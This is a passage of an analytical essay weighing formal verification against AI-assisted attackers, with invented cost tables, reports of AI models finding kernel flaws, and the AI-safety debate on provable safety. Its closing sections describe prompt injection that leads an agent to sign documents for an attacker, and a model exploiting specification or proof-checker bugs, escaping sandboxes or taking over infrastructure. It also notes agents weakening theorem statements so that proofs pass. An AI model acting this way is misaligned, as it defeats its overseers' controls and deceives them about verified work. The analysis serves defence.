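KASLR is a strange example of a hard barrier, though, because some of those attacks got past it by using one flaw to learn where the kernel was and another to write there. KASLR forces the attacker to find an extra flaw, and AI has made that easier. A proven kernel is a harder barrier than KASLR if its assumptions are true, but if one is false, an attacker can break the kernel by finding one more weakness, as with KASLR.

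Barriers can also have gaps that nobody has noticed. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old overflow flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and wrote an attack that takes over a file server from anywhere on the internet. The compiler normally adds a check that would catch such an overflow. But FreeBSD used a setting that adds the check only to functions containing arrays of characters, and this array held integers. The testers say they might have dismissed the flaw as unexploitable if the model hadn't exploited it.

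Mythos Preview also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, a program that keeps customers' software apart on shared cloud computers. The monitor's developers had used a language that prevents most memory errors, but code that interacts with hardware sometimes has to bypass those protections, and the flaw was in a section that did. The model couldn't turn the flaw into a working exploit. Researchers who tested verified systems found most of the faults in similar places, just outside the protected code.

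A comment in *macOS kernel memory corruption exploit* (2026) is more pessimistic. Apple spent five years adding hardware and software barriers to make this kind of attack prohibitively difficult, yet a small team built a working one for the M5 chip in under a week. This is bad news for anyone relying on barriers that only make attacks harder, but it is weak evidence about barriers that rule an attack out.

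### The example service at a tenth of the price

In the redesigned service, the proof raised the attacker's lowest cost from 80 to 180 (in thousands of dollars). The table shows how these invented costs change if AI makes some or all of the attack steps ten times cheaper.

| Steps that become ten times cheaper | Unproven kernel, either layout | Proven kernel, current layout | Proven kernel, redesigned layout |
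|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 100 | 180 |
| All | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| All except breaking the proof's assumptions | 8 | 10 | 153 |
| Only exploiting the parser and the unproven kernel | 8 | 100 | 153 |

If every attack becomes ten times cheaper, the proof still multiplies the attacker's cost in the redesigned service by 2.25, but it no longer deters a thief to whom the key is worth 100. Before, the attack cost 80 without the proof and 180 with it, so the proof made the theft unprofitable. Now the attack costs 18 even with the proof, and the thief makes a profit of 82. The proof changes the thief's decision only when the key is worth between 8 and 18. Owners of such keys didn't need the proof before, because attacking even the unproven system cost more than the key was worth.

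If AI can't help break the proof's assumptions, the factor rises to about 19, and the proof protects any key worth between 8 and 153. Almost all of the attacker's cost (150 out of 153) then comes from the kernel, so the owner is relying heavily on one number that nobody has measured.

In the current layout, the cost of tricking the administrator matters more. If AI lowers that cost too, the proof raises the attacker's cost only from 8 to 10, however strong its assumptions are. In the last row, AI helps only with flaws in the parser and the unproven kernel. The proof then multiplies the attacker's cost by 12.5 without any redesign, because AI has made the unproven software by far the weakest link. That scenario is probably too optimistic, since AI can also write the message that fools the administrator.

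AI-assisted attackers cancel the proof's gain if there is an easy route around the proven component or if they can easily search the proof's assumptions for one that fails, but not merely by being faster.

### Which assumptions a search can reach

AI-assisted attackers can clearly target some of the assumptions behind seL4's proof. The kernel has about 1,500 lines of unproven start-up and assembly code, which an AI model can read. The model can also look for settings that the proof doesn't cover.

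AI-assisted attackers can probably search specifications for flaws too. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues say that Mythos Preview can reliably distinguish what a program is meant to do from what it actually does. For example, it recognizes that a login function should admit only authorized users, and it found several ways around such functions. The same skill could help it find places where a specification permits something its writers never wanted.

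Timing leaks are a more worrying case, because many proofs leave them out. In 2025, AISLE's system found one in OpenSSL's code for SM2, a type of digital signature. On some ARM processors, the calculation time varied in a way that might have let a remote attacker recover the private key. A proof that the code calculated the right signature wouldn't have exposed the leak.

Row-hammer attacks are harder to search for than bugs in source code, because someone has to test the right type of memory chip. AI might suggest better access patterns, but it can't make the chip respond faster. The price of a row-hammer attack will probably fall less than the price of finding a bug in source code, although the results from Mythos and AISLE are about code and don't test this prediction.

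The owner can run the same searches before attackers do. Those 1,500 lines are less than 1% of the size of curl, so the owner could search them many times for the price of one pass through curl, and again whenever a better model comes out. A proof complements this kind of search because it removes most of the code that the search would have to cover.

Finding flaws before attackers do helps only if attackers would have found the same ones. *Examine Your Assumptions* describes one case in which they probably would have. Two teams using AI models from different companies found the same pair of serious flaws in the programming language PHP within days of each other. If such overlap is typical, fixing what the best models find removes flaws that attackers would also find, but it achieves much less if each search usually turns up different flaws.

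### Small targets become worth attacking

The mass-attacker argument gave owners of ordinary systems some comfort, because a criminal who needs thousands of victims can't afford to work on each one. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that AI removes much of this protection. They start from a simple formula:

value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit.

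An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper than one for a program with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper. Suppose each victim yields $2 and an exploit for the small program costs $50,000. An attacker who hits all 10,000 users earns $20,000 and loses $30,000, so the attack isn't worthwhile. If AI cuts the cost of the exploit to $5,000, the same attack makes a profit of $15,000, and there are many small programs to choose from.

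AI can also increase the profit per victim. Ordinary ransomware encrypts every victim's files and demands payment, because criminals don't have time to find out what each victim would pay most to protect. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues had language models search half a million emails from the company Enron. The models found over 600 passwords, with more than 95% of their hits correct. A conventional tool found slightly more than 300, with just under 70% correct. One model also found an executive's affair, which a criminal could use for blackmail. The conventional search cost $1.50 and the cheapest language models cost $60–100, but prices were falling quickly.

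In the earlier example, each of the 1,000 companies had a key worth 5 to a thief, and tricking an administrator cost 100 per company. If AI cuts that cost to 10, the attack still costs more than the key is worth. But if the thief also uses AI to find a more profitable use for each key, raising its value to 12, tricking every administrator becomes profitable. The proven kernel then no longer protects these companies in the current layout, but it still narrowly protects them in the redesigned one, because tuning a row-hammer attack to each company's chips costs at least 15.

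The paper, written in May 2025, deals with criminals who want money. It describes some of their attacks as still too expensive to use widely, and it assumes that AI is worse than human experts at finding flaws, which was much less true by 2026. Cheaper exploits don't remove every limit, however. A thief who steals bank passwords still needs money mules, and AI search doesn't increase their number.

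### Proofs are getting cheaper too

Defenders can use the same models to write proofs. seL4's first proof took 11 person-years. *When AI writes the software, who verifies it?* (2026) reports that, for lean-zip, Claude converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean "with minimal human guidance" and no special training in proving theorems. The resulting theorem, presented in *Lean* (De Moura, 2026), covers every compression level and any input smaller than about a gigabyte.

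Verifying a compression library is a different task from verifying a kernel, so comparing the two projects doesn't reliably measure how far costs have fallen. Other accounts suggest that people still have plenty to do. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can complete many complex proof steps alone but needs a human "project manager".

Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes the company's work on cryptographic protocols, in which Claude wrote the main definitions and theorem statements and most of the proofs. Succinct told its agents never to change a definition or theorem statement without explicit instructions. The rule matters because an easy way to prove a difficult theorem is to weaken it, and the proof checker would accept the weaker version. As proofs take less effort to write, a larger share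 of the remaining human work goes into deciding whether the theorem is the right one.

Suppose the price of a proof also falls to a tenth. If AI makes every attack step ten times cheaper, the proof in the redesigned service adds 10 to the attacker's cost instead of 100, so the defender gets the same protection per dollar as before. If the assumptions resist search, the cheaper proof adds 145 to the attacker's cost. An owner could also afford to prove the parser and other components. That helps in the weakest-link model, where the defender has to close many routes, although no proof closes the route through the administrator.

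Faster proofs may also change the case for waiting until attackers reveal the easiest route. Help Net Security reports that attackers exploited one AI-discovered flaw in remote-access software within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week. A proof that takes years would come too late to help, but one that takes weeks could follow an emergency patch and at least stop similar attacks later.

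Some defenders may decide to search for bugs and patch them instead of proving code correct. A commenter on AISLE's post who focuses on formal verification wrote that the OpenSSL results, apparently achieved without any formal methods, felt like a reason to change plans drastically. Searching covers the whole program and doesn't require a specification. But a search that finds nothing may have missed a bug that another run would find, and a patch has to be installed on every machine before attackers exploit the bug there.

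### The dispute within AI safety

People who work on AI safety disagree about how much proofs could achieve against AI systems far more capable than today's. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) take the most ambitious position in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement, and that checking a proof takes little computation. People could therefore require an AI to prove that each action it recommends is safe, and check the proof without having to trust or understand the AI.

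This works only if someone can state mathematically what "safe" means and how the action would affect the world. Tegmark and Omohundro think that physical, digital and even social systems can be modeled precisely enough. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a related approach that uses a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model, just as seL4's depends on the accuracy of its processor model.

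In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that such a model is possible any time soon. Formal verification works on fully specified rules and symbols, and he argues that we have nothing like such a complete description of physics, chemistry or biology. He advises extreme skepticism about strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

A reply under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that physics already has precise models of everything outside extreme conditions such as black holes and the early universe. Engineers also have formal models of their fields, with design rules for safe systems. That is a fair answer to the claim that the laws are missing, but a model can still leave something out. Row-hammer, for example, is consistent with the laws of physics, but the people who modeled computer memory didn't include it.

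Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, takes a more modest position. He calls verification one layer of Swiss cheese, meaning one imperfect defense among several. A proof can show that a program meets its specification but not that the specification matches the world, so attackers can still use side channels such as timing. By Dougherty's account, Omohundro would rather try to close the gap between specification and world than fully embrace defense in depth.

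The faults found in verified systems support Dougherty's position for now. People have overlooked assumptions even about processors and memory chips, which are far simpler than a society. Omohundro's goal would still be worth pursuing for small, well-understood systems, where each assumption that someone models and checks leaves attackers one fewer to search.

Dougherty also argues that even imperfect hardening of infrastructure has value. An AI system that had escaped its developers' control might find it harder to take over a well-protected power grid, and such threats could justify more protection than ordinary crime does.

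### When the unproven part is the AI model

Dougherty thinks proving things about a learned model itself is unworkable. He points to a 2024 attempt by Gross and colleagues, in which the computation needed to verify a proof grew almost with the cube of the model's width, even for toy models doing a toy task. At that rate, a model 100 times as wide would take nearly a million times as much computation to verify. If he is right, proofs can cover only the parts of the system around the model.

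Suppose an AI agent replaces the file parser in the redesigned service. An attacker can try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in an uploaded file in the hope that the agent follows them. If this costs almost nothing, the kernel accounts for almost all of the cost of the files route, so the proven kernel matters more when the owner can trust the agent less. The proof raises the route's cost from 50 to 150 at the original prices. At a tenth of those prices, it raises the cost from 5 to 15, or to 150 if the proof's assumptions resist search.

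But this holds only while the agent has no access to the key. If its job includes signing documents, a malicious file could get it to sign something for the attacker, with no escape needed. The kernel would no longer be a step that every attack shares, so its proof would add nothing against this one. The owner could give the agent access to a small signing program that accepts only certain documents, and prove that program correct instead.

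Attackers already target such permissions. According to Google data reported by Help Net Security, half of the flaws disclosed in AI-related software in 2026 were in frameworks that coordinate agents. Attackers exploit the parts of these frameworks that can run code, sometimes through prompt injection.

A stricter design would let the agent act only through code that it has proved to meet a specification written by people. Dougherty favors a version of this for software, and it resembles the proofs that Tegmark and Omohundro want for an AI's actions. Nobody has to understand the model, but the specification and the proof checker have to withstand it. A capable model might find a harmful program that the specification allows, or exploit a bug in the checker like those in Lean. Because it already runs inside the system, it could look for these flaws without breaking in first.

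Developers can also try to make the model less inclined to escape. Kovacs reports that Mythos 5.2 was less prone to breaking out of sandboxes in Anthropic's controlled tests, an empirical result about one model. The kernel's theorem applies to any program in the compartment, including a model trying to get out, but it does not protect against what the model does with the access it already has.
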